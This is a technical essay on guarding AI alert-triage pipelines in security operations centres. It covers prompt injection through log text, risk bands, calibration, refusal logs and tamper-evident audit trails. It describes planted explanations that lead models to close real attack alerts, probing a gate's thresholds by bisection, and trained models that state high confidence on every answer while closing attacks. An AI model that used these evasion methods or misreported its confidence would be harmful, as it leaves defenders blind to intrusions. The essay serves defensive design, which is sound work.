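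It reaches such decisions in up to three steps. A classifier trained on earlier runs examines the sequence of tool calls and the origins of their values, without interpreting the text, and allows the call, blocks it or passes it to the next step. For these unclear cases, code checks whether sensitive values have appeared in earlier legitimate runs and come from a trusted source in the current one. A language model judges the remaining cases against the user's request, which was necessary for only 3.1% of decisions.

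Sequeira and Iqbal replayed 5,380 recorded runs from seven agents, 2,081 of them with a successful attack. Averaged over the agents, Agent-Sentry blocked 96.8% of the attacks and allowed 96.4% of the harmless runs. The average rate of false blocks was therefore 3.6%, but it was 8.2% for the agent that worked on GitHub, because that agent's legitimate values often come from text that other people wrote.

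Agent-Sentry did much worse on the original tasks of two public benchmarks, which Sequeira and Iqbal had kept out of the training data. It still blocked 90.9% of attacks, but allowed only 64.4% of harmless runs. Many of these tasks require the agent to read a file and pay the bill in it, so every important value comes from an untrusted source. Sequeira and Iqbal consider such requests unrealistic, and expect real users to state at least some of the details themselves. But in a SOC, "investigate this alert" is a normal request, and nearly all the details come from the logs. The rate of false blocks in a security pipeline might therefore be closer to the rate on these tasks. A version with hand-written detectors instead of the trained classifier did better on them, allowing 79.1% of harmless runs and blocking 95.0% of attacks, which is encouraging for gates built from ordinary code.

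Agent-Sentry relies on the model that drives the agent to report where each value came from, and planted text may influence that report. Code checks some of the claims, for instance by looking for the value in the source that the model named, but Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge that the system still depends on the model. An invocation gate can avoid this problem on the first call about an alert by taking the origins from the log format before any model has processed the text. On later calls, the gate has the same problem if the request includes earlier model output.

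The method also does not cover attacks that only make the model summarise something wrongly, because it checks tool calls. Such attacks are the most important danger for alert summaries.

### When the attacker's text is the evidence

Source gating can easily remove evidence an analyst needs to see. The usernames in the failed logins might show that the attacker has an old staff list, and a web address in a server log may contain the whole attempted break-in. A rule that keeps all outsider text from the model would limit its help to routine alerts, although analysts most want help with the strange ones.

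Dai and Guerra-Manzanares's tests suggest that the loss is real. They gave four models 64 attacked cases for each of four SOC tasks. Removing text that resembled planted instructions, with no other protection, made severity ratings less accurate with all four models. Correct ratings fell from 47% to 27% with Claude Opus 4.5, for example, and from 73% to 59% with Qwen3-32B. The software removed text because of its content rather than its origin, so this is indirect evidence about source gating. But an origin rule would usually remove more text, so it could well do more harm.

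The mismatch was clearest when the models had to extract indicators of compromise, which are traces such as addresses and domains that help defenders find the same attacker elsewhere. The models recovered only 51% to 75% of the indicators with a filter meant for summaries, but 94% to 98% when the software first set aside possible indicators along with their sources.

One reply to the objection is to send the model facts derived from the text instead of the text itself. For the failed logins, ordinary code can compare the usernames with the staff directory and add "52% match current accounts" to the request, so the model gets the most telling fact without seeing any of the attacker's words. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparable result for agents that run IT systems: cleaning the incoming data according to its structure blocked planted entries without hurting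 normal performance.

When code cannot compute a useful fact, FIDES uses a second language model that has no tools. This model reads the hidden text and may return only values that fit a fixed schema. A SOC might, for example, let it choose from a list of attack types. Planted text can still lead this model to the wrong choice, but cannot pass a sentence to the main model. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection attack in the benchmark that Costa and colleagues used. With the policy checks off, hiding and revealing text lowered the agent's usefulness by 6.3% compared with a basic version.

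Somebody has to choose the derived facts beforehand, and a new kind of attack may show only in a detail that nobody thought to compute. The raw text then has to go to a person, as it would after any refusal.

The other approach is to let the model read the text but limit what its answer can change. Dai and Guerra-Manzanares tried this by using fixed rules to override the model's severity rating whenever the evidence contained certain signs of compromise. With all the text left in place, the rules alone raised the share of correct ratings to between 83% and 92%, depending on the model. Adding the cleaned and structured evidence raised it to between 88% and 95%. The researchers wrote the rules by hand for the kinds of scenario in the test, so the rules would probably help less with unfamiliar attacks. When a rule applies, it sets the severity regardless of the model's answer, so the pipeline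 could have skipped the call if it needed only a severity rating.

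## Limiting calls by risk band

A call about the failed logins can have a listed purpose, a known requester and clean text and still be a bad idea, because the alert may already be clear enough or a wrong answer may do too much harm. Risk bands deal with both problems. A risk band is a range of the alert's risk score to which one rule applies. The failed logins fall in the middle band of the example policy.

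### How a score becomes a band

Assigning a band takes two comparisons in code. The difficulty lies in the score. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, a study by Jérémy Canale, uses a score that is simple enough to follow by hand. Each detection that fires is a signal with a strength between 0 and 1. The software discounts signals from rules that fire often, then adds what is left to the risk of the person, device or service concerned:

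`weight = strength / (1 + firings per day / 10)`

`new risk = 1 − (1 − old risk) × (1 − weight)`

A rule that fires ten times a day counts at half strength. Suppose a server starts with a risk of 0 and two signals arrive with weights of 0.6 and 0.5. The first raises the risk to 0.6, and the second raises it to 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. A third signal with a weight of 0.5 would raise it to 0.9. If no more signals arrive, the risk halves every six hours.

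The software raises an alert when the risk is 0.7 or higher and either two signals agree or one is strong. In the complete system, alerts at 0.9 or higher go straight to an analyst, and the language model judges most of the others. Below 0.7 there are no alerts for the gate to check.

### How bad and how unsure

A score of 0.55 can mean that an alert is about as likely to be real as not, or that the threat it reports would do moderate harm if real. These meanings need different bands because the first describes uncertainty and the second describes severity.

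Suppose an alert has a probability p of being a real attack, missing the attack would cost L, and an analyst's review costs c. Closing the alert without a review costs p × L on average, so it is the cheaper choice only if

`p < c / L`

In an invented example, a missed intrusion on a test machine might cost as much as 20 reviews, so the limit is a 5% chance of intrusion. On the password server, it might cost as much as 10,000 reviews, so the limit is 0.01%. Few teams would trust a detector to distinguish 0.01% from 0.1%, so in practice a person should see every alert on that server, whatever its score. Severity bands therefore have one boundary, above which the model plays no part in closing alerts.

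An uncertainty band has two boundaries, and the language model is called only when the detector's score falls between them. A second opinion is useful only if it could change what happens next, and it rarely will when the detector is nearly sure either way.

A gate can't separate severity from uncertainty if it receives a single score that combines them. A score of 0.55 could result from even odds of a problem on a test machine or a slight suspicion about the password server. A gate that receives two numbers can check severity first and then uncertainty. Designers have defined the risk bands in several ways.

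### Calling the model only when the detector is unsure

*CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses an uncertainty band to check the commands that a language model agent tries to run on a computer. Ordinary code scores each command on its type, the files it touches, its structure and its resemblance to known dangerous patterns. CARE allows the command if the weighted sum of these scores is below a lower threshold, denies it if the sum is above an upper threshold, and otherwise marks it "warn". Only commands marked "warn" can go to a language model, and CARE denies even these without a call if one piece of evidence is strong enough, such as access to a file that holds secrets. If the model is unsure, it should deny the command.

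Of 549 test commands, 23 reached the model. When CARE ran without a model and blocked every command it warned about, it wrongly stopped 6 of the 329 harmless commands. The model corrected three of these errors, all on commands that copied files between machines. This lowered the rate of false blocks from 1.82% to 0.91%, but a difference of three commands could easily be chance (p = 0.25).

The stronger argument for the band is that decisions on this test were slower and worse when the same model judged every command. The model caught 67.3% of the dangerous commands, compared with 75.9% for CARE, and blocked 11.25% of the harmless ones. It took an average of 46 milliseconds per command, compared with 2.3 for CARE.

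CARE missed 53 of the 220 dangerous commands with or without the model. All 53 must have scored below the lower threshold, since the version without a model blocks everything above it. A better model would not have caught any of them, because commands below that threshold never reach the model. Similarly, if a SOC pipeline automatically closes low-scoring alerts, nobody sees an attack that scores low. One remedy is to send analysts a small random sample of low-scoring alerts.

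*A Multi-Layer Cloud-IDS Pipeline with LLM and Adaptive Q-Learning Calibration* (Ali, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applies an uncertainty band to intrusion detection. The system monitors network traffic, activity on each host machine, and the hypervisor, which is the software that runs virtual machines. At each layer, a conventional classifier labels each event as an attack or harmless and assigns a confidence score. Events that score below a threshold go to a language model, unless they closely resemble a stored attack. A learning program sets a separate threshold for each layer, with rewards for correct confident labels and penalties for unnecessary calls. The table compares the learned thresholds with a fixed threshold of 0.85, on 5,000 events per layer.

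| Layer | Learned threshold | Calls, fixed threshold | Calls, learned threshold | The model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.81 | 195 | 178 | 175 attack, 3 unsure |
| Host | 0.66 | 2,335 | 749 | 385 attack, 236 harmless, 128 unsure |
| Hypervisor | 0.87 | 159 | 182 | 1 attack, 181 unsure |

Calls fell by 59%, from 2,689 to 1,109, and all of the reduction came from the host layer. In that layer, the system now accepts 1,586 labels with confidence between 0.66 and 0.85 that it would previously have sent to the model. If those confidence values were accurate, the classifier would mislabel 15% to 34% of these events, or roughly 240 to 540. The host layer is also the weakest, since only 59% of the events it reported as attacks were attacks, and it found 62% of the real ones. Ali and colleagues write that the reduction did not compromise detection, but they give no detection scores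 for the fixed threshold.

The hypervisor results (on synthetic data) show another weakness of uncertainty bands. The language model decided one of 182 calls and returned an uncertain result for the rest. When a detector's result is uncertain because evidence is missing, a language model given the same evidence can add little, so the alert could go straight to a person.

### Fixed outcomes for named cases

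A severity rule can also apply only to specific kinds of case. *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* (de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González, 2026) used a simulated bank to compare a model that had only a written policy with one that worked behind fixed rules. The model had to choose one of five outcomes for each case, from approval to refusal. Seven of the rules ran before the call. One declined any case with a risk score above 0.9 and a sanctions warning. Another sent transactions over $1 million with a risk score above 0.7 to a person, and a third did the same for every case with an insider warning, regardless of the score. The seven rules settled about 23% of the cases without a call.

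The decisions' agreement with the correct answers rose from 0.43 to 0.88, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. This improvement cannot all be credited to the gate, because the researchers generated the correct answers with rules based on the same risk scores and warnings that the gate used.

The gate also decided too few cases to explain the full rise in accuracy, which was 48.7 percentage points, from 42.2% to 90.9%. Fixed rules decided 32.7% of the cases, including those where a further rule overruled the model after the call. Even if the model alone would have got all of these wrong, the rules could account for only 32.7 points. At least 16 points must have come from the other measures, such as making the model write three candidate decisions and redo weak arguments.

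Two of the stress tests are more useful for designing bands. When the researchers moved many of the risk scores to within 0.05 of a threshold and reduced the information in the files, agreement fell to 0.53. When they removed warnings at random and made the files less complete, it fell to 0.29. A rule that declines sanctions cases can't catch a case whose sanctions warning is missing.

Fixed rules have one clear advantage over a model, which is that their results don't depend on wording. When researchers described the same facts in softer language and a different order, the model with only the written policy changed its decision in 33% of cases. Adding fixed rules reduced this to 26%, and the remaining changes came from cases the model still decided. A SOC could write similar rules for any alert on the password server or any use of an emergency account. These rules should send the case to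 a person, since an automatic response to a false alarm can itself do damage.

### Sending the riskiest alerts straight to analysts

Canale measured what happens to attacks when a model can close alerts. The test environment simulates a company with 200 people, 343 devices, 35 kinds of log and about 415,000 events a day, and is modelled on Google's published descriptions of its own systems. The logs contain traces of 26 types of attack, along with harmless events that resemble them, such as nightly backups. The simulator records which events belong to which attack, so Canale could count the attacks that disappeared from the analysts' queue. This is rarely possible with real logs, because nobody has a complete list of the attacks in them.

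In the first test, the model judged every alert. Earlier stages had detected 39 of 73 attacks, along with 32.7 false positives (false alarms) a day. Two versions of Google's Gemini removed about 90% of the false positives, leaving 2.7 to 3.3 a day. They also closed every alert belonging to 12 to 17 of the 39 detected attacks (31% to 44%). As a result, the share of all attacks that analysts could see fell from 53% to between 30% and 37%.

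In the complete pipeline, rare and severe signals go directly to analysts, and so does any alert with a risk of 0.9 or more. The model judges the rest, but it can close an alert only if it states a confidence of at least 0.9. Canale also improved the earlier stages, which now use better-tuned rules and spread risk between connected accounts, devices and services.

Canale ran this pipeline on three simulated two-day periods containing 209 attacks. The earlier stages detected 127 of them, with 17.8 false positives a day. Of those 127, 102 reached analysts whatever the model answered, and whether the other 25 did depended on its answer. Gemini 4 removed none of the 25 and cut false positives to 5.8 a day, so analysts still saw 61% of all attacks.

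A count of zero in 25 is compatible with a true erasure rate of one in nine. If the model erased each such attack independently with probability q, the chance of seeing none erased would be (1 − q)^25, which stays above 5% until q reaches about 11%. Many of the attacks came from the same simulated company in the same two days, so they are probably not fully independent, which weakens the evidence further. Canale then generated three fresh periods after fixing the configuration. The pipeline kept 57% of the attacks in them, again at 5.8 false positives a day, but the model erased four.

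Much also depends on which model works inside the band. Canale put five into the same position on the first three periods:

| Model | False positives a day | Attacks erased, of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 | 5.8 | 0 |
| Gemini flash-lite | 11.1 | 1 |
| Small local model, one round of training | 2.2 | 15 |
| The same, with reinforcement learning added | 7.5 | 4 |
| Small local model, two rounds of training | 10.2 | 0 |

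The model with the fewest false positives was the most dangerous one. The confidence rule did not restrain the three local models, because they had learned to state a confidence of 0.9 with every answer. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its answers, could also push a model towards closing alerts for real attacks. In Canale's setup, the average reward was 1 − 2p for closing an alert with probability p of being an attack and 0.5p for passing it on for review, so closing had the higher reward whenever p was below 40%. On attack types left out of the training, all six models trained this way closed more attack alerts (43% to 86%) than the model they started from (36%). Canale thinks the reward may be the cause but could not test this directly.

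A risk band cannot help with an attack that never raises an alert. The pipeline found 88% of attacks of the types Canale had used to tune the rules, but only 17% of the other types.

### What the gate itself contributed

The study lost 31% to 44% of attacks in the first test and none in the second, but its separate tests of the parts showed that most of this improvement did not come from the gate. Canale's conclusion comes close to crediting the gate with all of it, since it attributes the pipeline's success to a policy deciding first what the model may close.

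The largest effect came from the earlier stages. In one simulated period, Gemini 4 kept 37% of the attacks when it ran after the simpler detection stage and 67% when it ran after the improved one, with 3.3 false positives a day in both cases. This is partly because the improved stage raises alerts on several accounts and devices for each attack. In the three main periods, Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that showed traces of an attack, but every attack had at least one other alert that stayed open.

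The limits on what the model could close stopped it from closing four of the 209 attacks, but added 2.5 false positives a day. The direct route for severe signals added at most 1.9 percentage points.

Refusing the call for high-risk alerts changed no decisions, because other rules already prevented the model from closing an alert with a risk score of 0.9 or more. The refusal eliminated 19% of the calls and avoided a wait of about seven seconds on each of the most urgent alerts. It saved little money, since the calls for two simulated days cost about $2.

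Keeping high-risk alerts from the model has two other likely benefits, which Canale did not measure. Text that an attacker planted in such an alert cannot influence a summary or recommendation, because the model never reads it. The analyst also forms a view without seeing a verdict from the model, which may reduce the over-reliance that practitioners fear.

The simulation made the pipeline's task easier in some respects. Every system kept logs, and every account could be matched to its owner and devices. The simulation also produced about 49 attacks a day for 200 people, far more than a real company of that size would face. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Canale's pipelines detected a simulated intrusion only once when limited to 100 false positives a day.

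### What a bypass costs and saves

An invented example isolates the effect of letting high-risk alerts bypass the model. A SOC receives 1,000 alerts, of which 960 are false alarms and 40 each come from a different attack. The model closes 35% of the attack alerts and 90% of the false alarms, close to the rates Canale found without a policy.

If the model judges everything, it closes 14 attacks and 864 false alarms. Analysts get 26 attacks and 96 false alarms.

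Now suppose that the high band contains 32 of the attacks and 96 of the false alarms, and that these go straight to analysts. The model judges the other 8 attacks and 864 false alarms, with the same error rates:

`attacks seen = 32 + 8 × 0.65 = 37.2`

`false alarms seen = 96 + 864 × 0.10 = 182.4`

Analysts get about 37 attacks and 182 false alarms, an increase of 11 attacks and 86 false alarms. That is roughly eight more false alarms for each extra attack. If each false alarm takes five minutes to discard, each extra attack adds about 40 minutes of work, which most teams would probably accept. The pipeline also makes 872 calls instead of 1,000.

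The calculation assumes that the model makes errors at the same rate in every band, which is unlikely. Attacks with middling scores tend to have weaker evidence, so the model may close more of them. But even if it closed all eight, analysts would still see 32 attacks, six more than without the bypass. The number of extra false alarms is harder to predict, and the total could rise well above 182 if the model is worse at recognising harmless alerts in the middle band.

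Almost all of the benefit depends on the score. If a useless score let a random 128 alerts skip the model, about 5 would be attacks and 123 would be false alarms. Analysts would then receive 28 attacks and 207 false alarms, which is much more work for two extra attacks. A team should therefore check how many past attacks scored above the threshold before it relies on the band.

### Scores that mislead

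A score is well calibrated if it matches the actual frequency of attacks. For example, about 80% of the alerts scored 0.8 should be real attacks. One measure of this is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for an attack and 0 for a false alarm. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. Canale's simpler risk score was useful for ranking alerts, but its Brier score was 0.24, barely better than always answering 50%. The improved version got 0.10. The two Gemini models' stated confidence scored poorly, at 0.18 and 0.25.

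Bad calibration harms some rules more than others. If analysts take the 50 highest-scoring alerts each day, the scores only have to be in roughly the right order. The cost rule p < c / L needs calibrated probabilities. A fixed threshold such as 0.9 falls in between, because it works as long as the scores mean the same thing as when someone chose the threshold.

The thresholds that separate risk bands may not keep the same false positive rate for long. Canale trained a malware classifier on three months of files and tested it on the next eleven. The classifier ranked malware above harmless files almost perfectly throughout, but a threshold that should have flagged 0.1% of harmless files flagged 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another. A team that checked only the ranking would not have noticed. Canale recommends watching the number of alerts a threshold produces, which for a gate means counting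 the alerts in each band every week.

An uncertainty band works worst when the classifier is confidently wrong. Another of Canale's classifiers, which reads a program's raw bytes, was trained without any harmless software built with one common set of programming tools. It gave 18% of such harmless programs a malware score above 0.999. A gate that calls the model only for uncertain scores would not have sent it any of these programs. Malware with a wrongly low score would likewise fall in the low band and not reach the model.

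### Attackers who influence the score

An attacker who cannot write any text into an alert may still be able to change its score, for example by exploiting the discount for frequent signals. Canale added 300 harmless new programs a day to the simulated company, which reduced the "new program" signal to one thirty-first of its strength. Detection of attacks that used new malicious programs fell from 70% to 5%. No attacker added the harmless programs in that test, but anyone who can make a rule fire often could have a similar effect, and anyone on the internet can do so with failed logins.

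Because half of the risk disappears every six hours, an attacker who spreads an intrusion over several days may also never reach 0.9. A longer half-life would help, but when Canale lengthened it from one hour to 24, false positives rose from 9.7 to 120 a day.

An attacker can also benefit from pushing scores up. A flood of high-band alerts takes up the analysts' time while the real intrusion continues elsewhere. If the gate responds to the full queue by raising the threshold, the attacker has also moved other alerts into the band where the model can close them. It is safer to group alerts with the same cause, so that a thousand failed logins from one address become a single item.

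An alert in the middle band also gives the attacker a chance to influence the model. Canale had a second model write text for fields that an attacker controls. It saw only the verdict and then tried again. The text that worked gave an innocent explanation for the activity and contained no instructions. Among attacks that flash-lite had not already closed by itself, this method succeeded in 22% of cases at the first attempt and 56% within eight. The second figure fell to 30% when the model could close alerts only at high confidence and below a risk of 0.9. Against Gemini 4, the method succeeded in 17% of cases, or 8% with the same limits.

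Against the complete pipeline, the same approach erased none of seven attacks. In two of them, Gemini 4 closed the targeted alert, but another alert remained that the attacker couldn't affect. Seven cases are too few to be very reassuring, because the result is compatible with a true success rate of up to 35%.

### What a guarantee on a threshold covers

Instead of picking a threshold by judgment, a team can calculate one that comes with a statistical guarantee. Li (2026), in *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions*, examines a method called conformal risk control. It takes a set of alerts with known correct answers, looks at how the classifier scored those answers, and sets a threshold to match a chosen error limit, such as 5%. Afterwards, the system acts on its own only if exactly one answer passes the threshold, and otherwise passes the alert to an analyst.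 The guarantee is that

`P(the system acts and is wrong) ≤ 5%`

This is a statement about all alerts, including those the system left to people. A system that never acts is never wrong, so it satisfies the guarantee without doing any work. Li separates the two parts:

`overall error = share of alerts acted on × error rate among those`

In one test, a model acted on 9.9% of the alerts and was wrong on 36.3% of those. Its error rate across all alerts was 3.6%, within the 5% limit. An analyst who read "at most 5% errors" on a dashboard would probably have trusted the model's automatic answers far too much.

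Li's remedy is to also require a minimum share of automatic decisions. If the overall error is at most 5% and the system acts on at least 80% of alerts, then at most 5/80, or 6.25%, of its automatic answers are wrong. A team can estimate the share of alerts the system acts on from recent alerts, without knowing the correct answers.

Li tested the method on 18 combinations of language model and data set, with four error limits each. In 65 of these 72 tests, the error stayed within the limit on all five random splits of the data. With a limit of 5%, the systems correctly handled an average of 83.4% of the alerts by themselves.

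In these tests, every alert was a real attack, and the task was to choose its type from two or three options. Closing alerts as harmless is a different problem because attacks are rare. In the invented SOC above, 40 of 1,000 alerts were attacks, so a model that closed every alert would be wrong only 4% of the time. It would satisfy a 5% error limit while missing every attack. A useful guarantee would have to limit the share of attacks that the model closes.

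Any such guarantee also holds only if future alerts resemble the ones used to set the threshold. In eight tests, Li applied thresholds set on one data set to another, and the error stayed below 5% each time. But in the worst case the system handled only 4.3% of the alerts correctly by itself and left the rest to analysts. The tests covered ordinary differences between networks, but an attacker can look for alerts unlike any in the calibration set, which the guarantee does not cover.

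The data needed for a guarantee on missed attacks would be hard to collect. Li found that 200 labelled alerts were enough to set the threshold, but all 200 were attacks. A random sample of 200 alerts from the invented SOC would contain about eight attacks. If the model closed none of those eight, it could still be closing as many as 31% of all attacks.

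## Recording refusals

When the gate refuses a call, the provider never receives it and so has no log of it. Unless the calling program keeps its own log, the gate's record is the only evidence that the call was attempted. A "refused" counter on a dashboard is a poor substitute, because it tends to count every call that produced no usable answer, not only those the gate refused.

### Four events behind one counter

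| Event | Has the model read the text? | What a sudden rise may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Gate refusal | no | a new program, a new policy version, or somebody testing the rules |
| Model refusal | yes | a new model version, or alerts that read like requests for help with an attack |
| Answer rejected by validation | yes | a changed template, or planted text that altered the answer |
| Timeout | perhaps | an overloaded network or provider |

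A combined count of gate refusals and model refusals can stay level while both change. Suppose a team widens its whitelist, and gate refusals fall from 200 to 100 a week. In the same week the provider changes its model, and model refusals rise from 20 to 120. The combined count is 220 before and after. The team can reduce gate refusals by editing its own policy, but it has much less control over a model that declines legitimate defensive work.

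Distinguishing gate refusals from model refusals also matters for confidentiality. A gate refusal keeps the text from reaching an outside provider, whereas a model refusal happens after the provider has received it. The analyst's screen may show both as "request declined". A timeout is best recorded as "sent, no answer", because the provider may have processed the request and replied too late.

When a gate fails closed, the record should give those refusals a separate reason, such as "risk score unavailable". Otherwise a reader could mistake a crash in the scoring program for a strict policy.

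### One record, field by field

At 02:14 the triage service asks the model for a verdict on the failed logins. Verdicts aren't on the example policy's list, so the gate refuses and writes this record (invented, like the alert):

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Event | gate refusal |
| Time | 14 March, 02:14:07 UTC |
| Gate | gate 2 |
| Requester | triage service |
| Alert | number 48213 |
| Purpose | verdict on an alert |
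| Text origins | rule name: internal; number of attempts: fixed form; usernames: outsider text |
| Risk score and band | 0.55, middle |
| Failed rule | purpose not listed |
| Policy version | 7 |
| Hash of the input | 5c1e… (64 characters in full) |
| What happened to the alert | left open, sent to the tier 1 queue |

Control AU-3 in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), from the US standards institute NIST, is a general list of what an audit record should establish. Tarleton State University's *AU-3* reproduces the wording: the type of event, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and the identity of the people or things involved. The record above covers all six. For the outcome, the control's guidance, reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *AU-03 Content of Audit Records*, suggests "success or fail indications". That is too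 coarse here, because all four events in the first table would count as failures.

AU-3 applies to every kind of system, so it doesn't mention purposes, text origins or risk bands. A refusal record needs them so that an engineer can rerun the decision under the same policy version. The gate should therefore store all four inputs, including those that passed.

It should also run every check before it answers, even after one fails. Under a strict origin rule, this request would also have failed because of the usernames. A developer who saw only "purpose not listed" might spend two weeks getting verdicts approved and then have the request refused again because of its origin.

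The hash is a short string computed from the input, which can be any length. The same text always gives the same string, and nobody can work back from the string to a long, unpredictable text. *Secure LLM Usage* (Aurelius and Vitruvius, 2026), a design guide for companies, recommends logging a hash of the user's prompt. For the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), it recommends logging an identifier instead of the content. If a dispute arises, the team can hash the original text, which is still in the SIEM, and compare the two strings.

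Short inputs weaken this protection. Someone who wants to find the username behind a hash can hash all 5,000 names in the staff directory and look for a match, which takes a computer well under a second. A keyed hash mixes a secret key into the calculation, so anyone without the key can't do this.

### What the records are for

People soon complain when a whitelist wrongly blocks them, but the same mistake can go unnoticed when the requester is a program. The triage service, for example, may catch the error and carry on, leaving the analyst with an alert that has no summary. Somebody therefore has to check the refusals for wrongly blocked work, and the easiest way is to group them by requester, purpose and failed rule. If 540 of one week's 600 refusals are recorded as "triage service, verdict on an alert, purpose not listed", the cause is probably a single software release.

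Developers asked for verdicts 540 times, which shows demand but not whether verdicts are safe, so the count alone doesn't settle how to respond. Teams can use the last field of the record to find refused alerts that neither a person nor a fixed rule later decided. They can also use the record's fields to see what a new policy would refuse before they enforce it.

Refusals may also come from someone trying to get past the checks. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists warning signs for applications built on language models. It treats several near-duplicates of denied requests as a strong sign of attempts to get past a refusal. Other signs are rapid changes in what a session asks for and request volumes that keep approaching a limit without exceeding it. This is a position paper without measurements, so it doesn't show how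 often these signs would raise false alarms.

When refusals are used to detect probing, the obvious false alarm is a retry loop. A faulty program may send the same refused request 500 times, with one purpose and one hash, while a person who is probing changes something each time. Since most programs have only one or two purposes, a simple signal of probing is the number of different purposes refused for one requester in an hour. Hashes can't identify near-duplicate requests, because adding one space changes the hash completely. To find near-duplicates, the gate has to compare the texts when they arrive and store only a similarity score.

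The person who typed the usernames is unlikely to be probing the gate, because its answer goes to the triage service and doesn't appear on the login form. The prober is more likely to be someone with stolen credentials, a curious employee, or an agent already misdirected by planted text.

An auditor can check that the gate enforced its rules in March by rerunning each record under the policy version that applied to it. A mismatch points to a faulty gate or an altered record. The rerun does not test whether the recorded inputs were correct. If the software had mislabelled the usernames as internal, the rerun would use the same wrong label and match the recorded decision.

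European law may eventually require some systems to keep logs of this sort. Article 12 of the EU AI Act (official wording on the European Commission's *Article 12* page) requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. The article doesn't mention refusals, and it doesn't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 EU law, delayed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and until 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product laws in Annex I. Most systems already in use by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

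Whether an alert triage tool counts as high-risk depends on its use. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists employment screening, credit scoring, biometrics, education and critical infrastructure as examples from Annex III. A tool that sorts alerts about a company's servers doesn't obviously fit any of these. A power company using the tool, or an employer using it to rate staff behaviour, would have to check the annex itself.

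*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors may not be enough, even for systems that Article 12 covers. Its argument concerns work that people and AI share, where many failures come from unclear roles and poor delegation. When the gate refuses a call and passes the alert to an analyst, the field for what happened to the alert records that handover.

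That handover can be crucial to investigating an incident. Suppose the team learns two days later that one of the login attempts succeeded. The gate's log shows a refused verdict at 02:14 and a permitted summary at 02:15, with a count in place of the usernames. The ticket system shows that an analyst closed the alert at 02:40. Planted text in the usernames therefore can't have misled the model, but the summary lacked the clue about real employees' names, which might have changed the analyst's mind. Investigators can reconstruct this only if the gate records permitted calls in the same format as refusals and under the same alert number.

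### Protecting the log from changes

Intruders who have probed the gate and employees who have made embarrassing mistakes both have a reason to delete refusal records. Append-only storage guards against this by accepting new records but no changes or deletions. NIST lists ways to strengthen this protection, including write-once media, storage on a physically separate system, and a rule that two people must approve a deletion.

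Hash chaining makes changes visible if somebody manages them anyway. Each record gets a hash that also depends on the hash before it:

`h(n) = H( h(n−1) followed by record n )`

If someone edits record 2, its contents no longer match h(2). Recalculating h(2) breaks the match with h(3), and so on to the end of the log. But an intruder who can write to the whole log can recalculate every later hash in seconds. The intruder can also cut off the last 50 records, because a shorter chain is still valid.

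The team therefore has to keep the latest hash and the number of records somewhere the intruder can't reach. If the gate copies both to another system every ten minutes, an intruder can rewrite at most the last ten minutes of records unnoticed. The gate can also sign the hashes. In the form NIST describes, it signs with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An intruder who steals the secret key can produce valid signatures, so the key shouldn't be stored with the log.

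An intact chain proves that nobody has changed the records since the gate wrote them, but not that the records were true or that every event was logged. An event can go unlogged if the gate crashes between deciding and writing, a program bypasses the gate, or an administrator switches logging off. NIST warns that privileged users who are themselves under audit may inhibit the auditing or modify its records, and it recommends giving only some privileged users control of logging.

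Missing records show up only in a comparison with another source:

`requests sent = calls allowed + calls refused`

The provider's bill gives an independent count of allowed calls. Refused calls never reach the provider, so the gate's record of them can be checked only against counts kept by the calling programs. If the triage service has counted 5,000 requests and the gate's log holds 4,400 allowed and 590 refused, ten requests are missing from the log. This comparison is unreliable if one person can edit both logs.

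The gate should write its record before it returns a decision. If the log is unavailable, refusing the call is safer, since a refused alert still goes to a person. However, this means a full disk can stop every use of the model.

### Whether to tell the requester why

The example policy returns a reason with each refusal, which helps honest callers. The triage service could replace the usernames with a count only because the refusal identified outsider text as the problem. Similarly, a developer who sees "purpose not listed" knows which document to open, but might restart the server first if the message were just "error". However, the same reasons show hostile callers what to change.

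*KAIJU* (Guerin and Guerin, 2026) argues for generic errors. In its system, a language model plans an agent's tool calls and ordinary code carries them out. Before each call, the code checks that the tool is on a list, that its impact does not exceed a ceiling, and that an external service approves this use. Impact is 0 for reading, 1 for writing and 2 for deleting. The ceiling depends on who started the task. For example, it is 0 for a routine scheduler and 1 for a human operator. If the model proposes deleting a file during an operator's task, the code blocks the call because the impact of 2 exceeds the ceiling of 1.

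After a refusal, the model receives only a message that the step failed, the same message it would receive if the tool had broken. Guerin and Guerin point out that in an ordinary agent, the rejection message goes back into the model's context, and the model can then rephrase the command or try another tool until something passes. They cite a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues in which attackers who adapted to what they observed broke all twelve defences tested.

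Those defences relied on training, prompts and filters, which clever wording can sometimes get past. With a closed list, by contrast, knowing that verdicts aren't on it doesn't help anyone obtain one. Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers not to rely on attackers' ignorance of the mechanism at all. Guerin and Guerin also discuss Progent, a system that returns its refusals to the agent, and report that no attack on it succeeded in a public benchmark. This is only weak evidence for giving reasons, because a fixed set of benchmark attacks may not use the feedback.

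*KAIJU* also narrows the feedback channel without closing it. After a failed step, a helper model examines the error and may try different parameters or another tool, so a blocked call can still lead to a second attempt. The planning model sees only the tools it may use, which already gives it most of the list. Even a refusal with no explanation reveals information. Someone who can influence a risk score and see whether the call went through can locate a threshold to within 0.01 in seven attempts by halving the remaining range each time.

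Guerin and Guerin measured speed and completed tasks but didn't test any of this against attacks, and they acknowledge that they have not formally verified the safety properties. The case for generic errors therefore rests on the argument, which is strongest when a language model writes the next request and weakest when a fixed-purpose program does.

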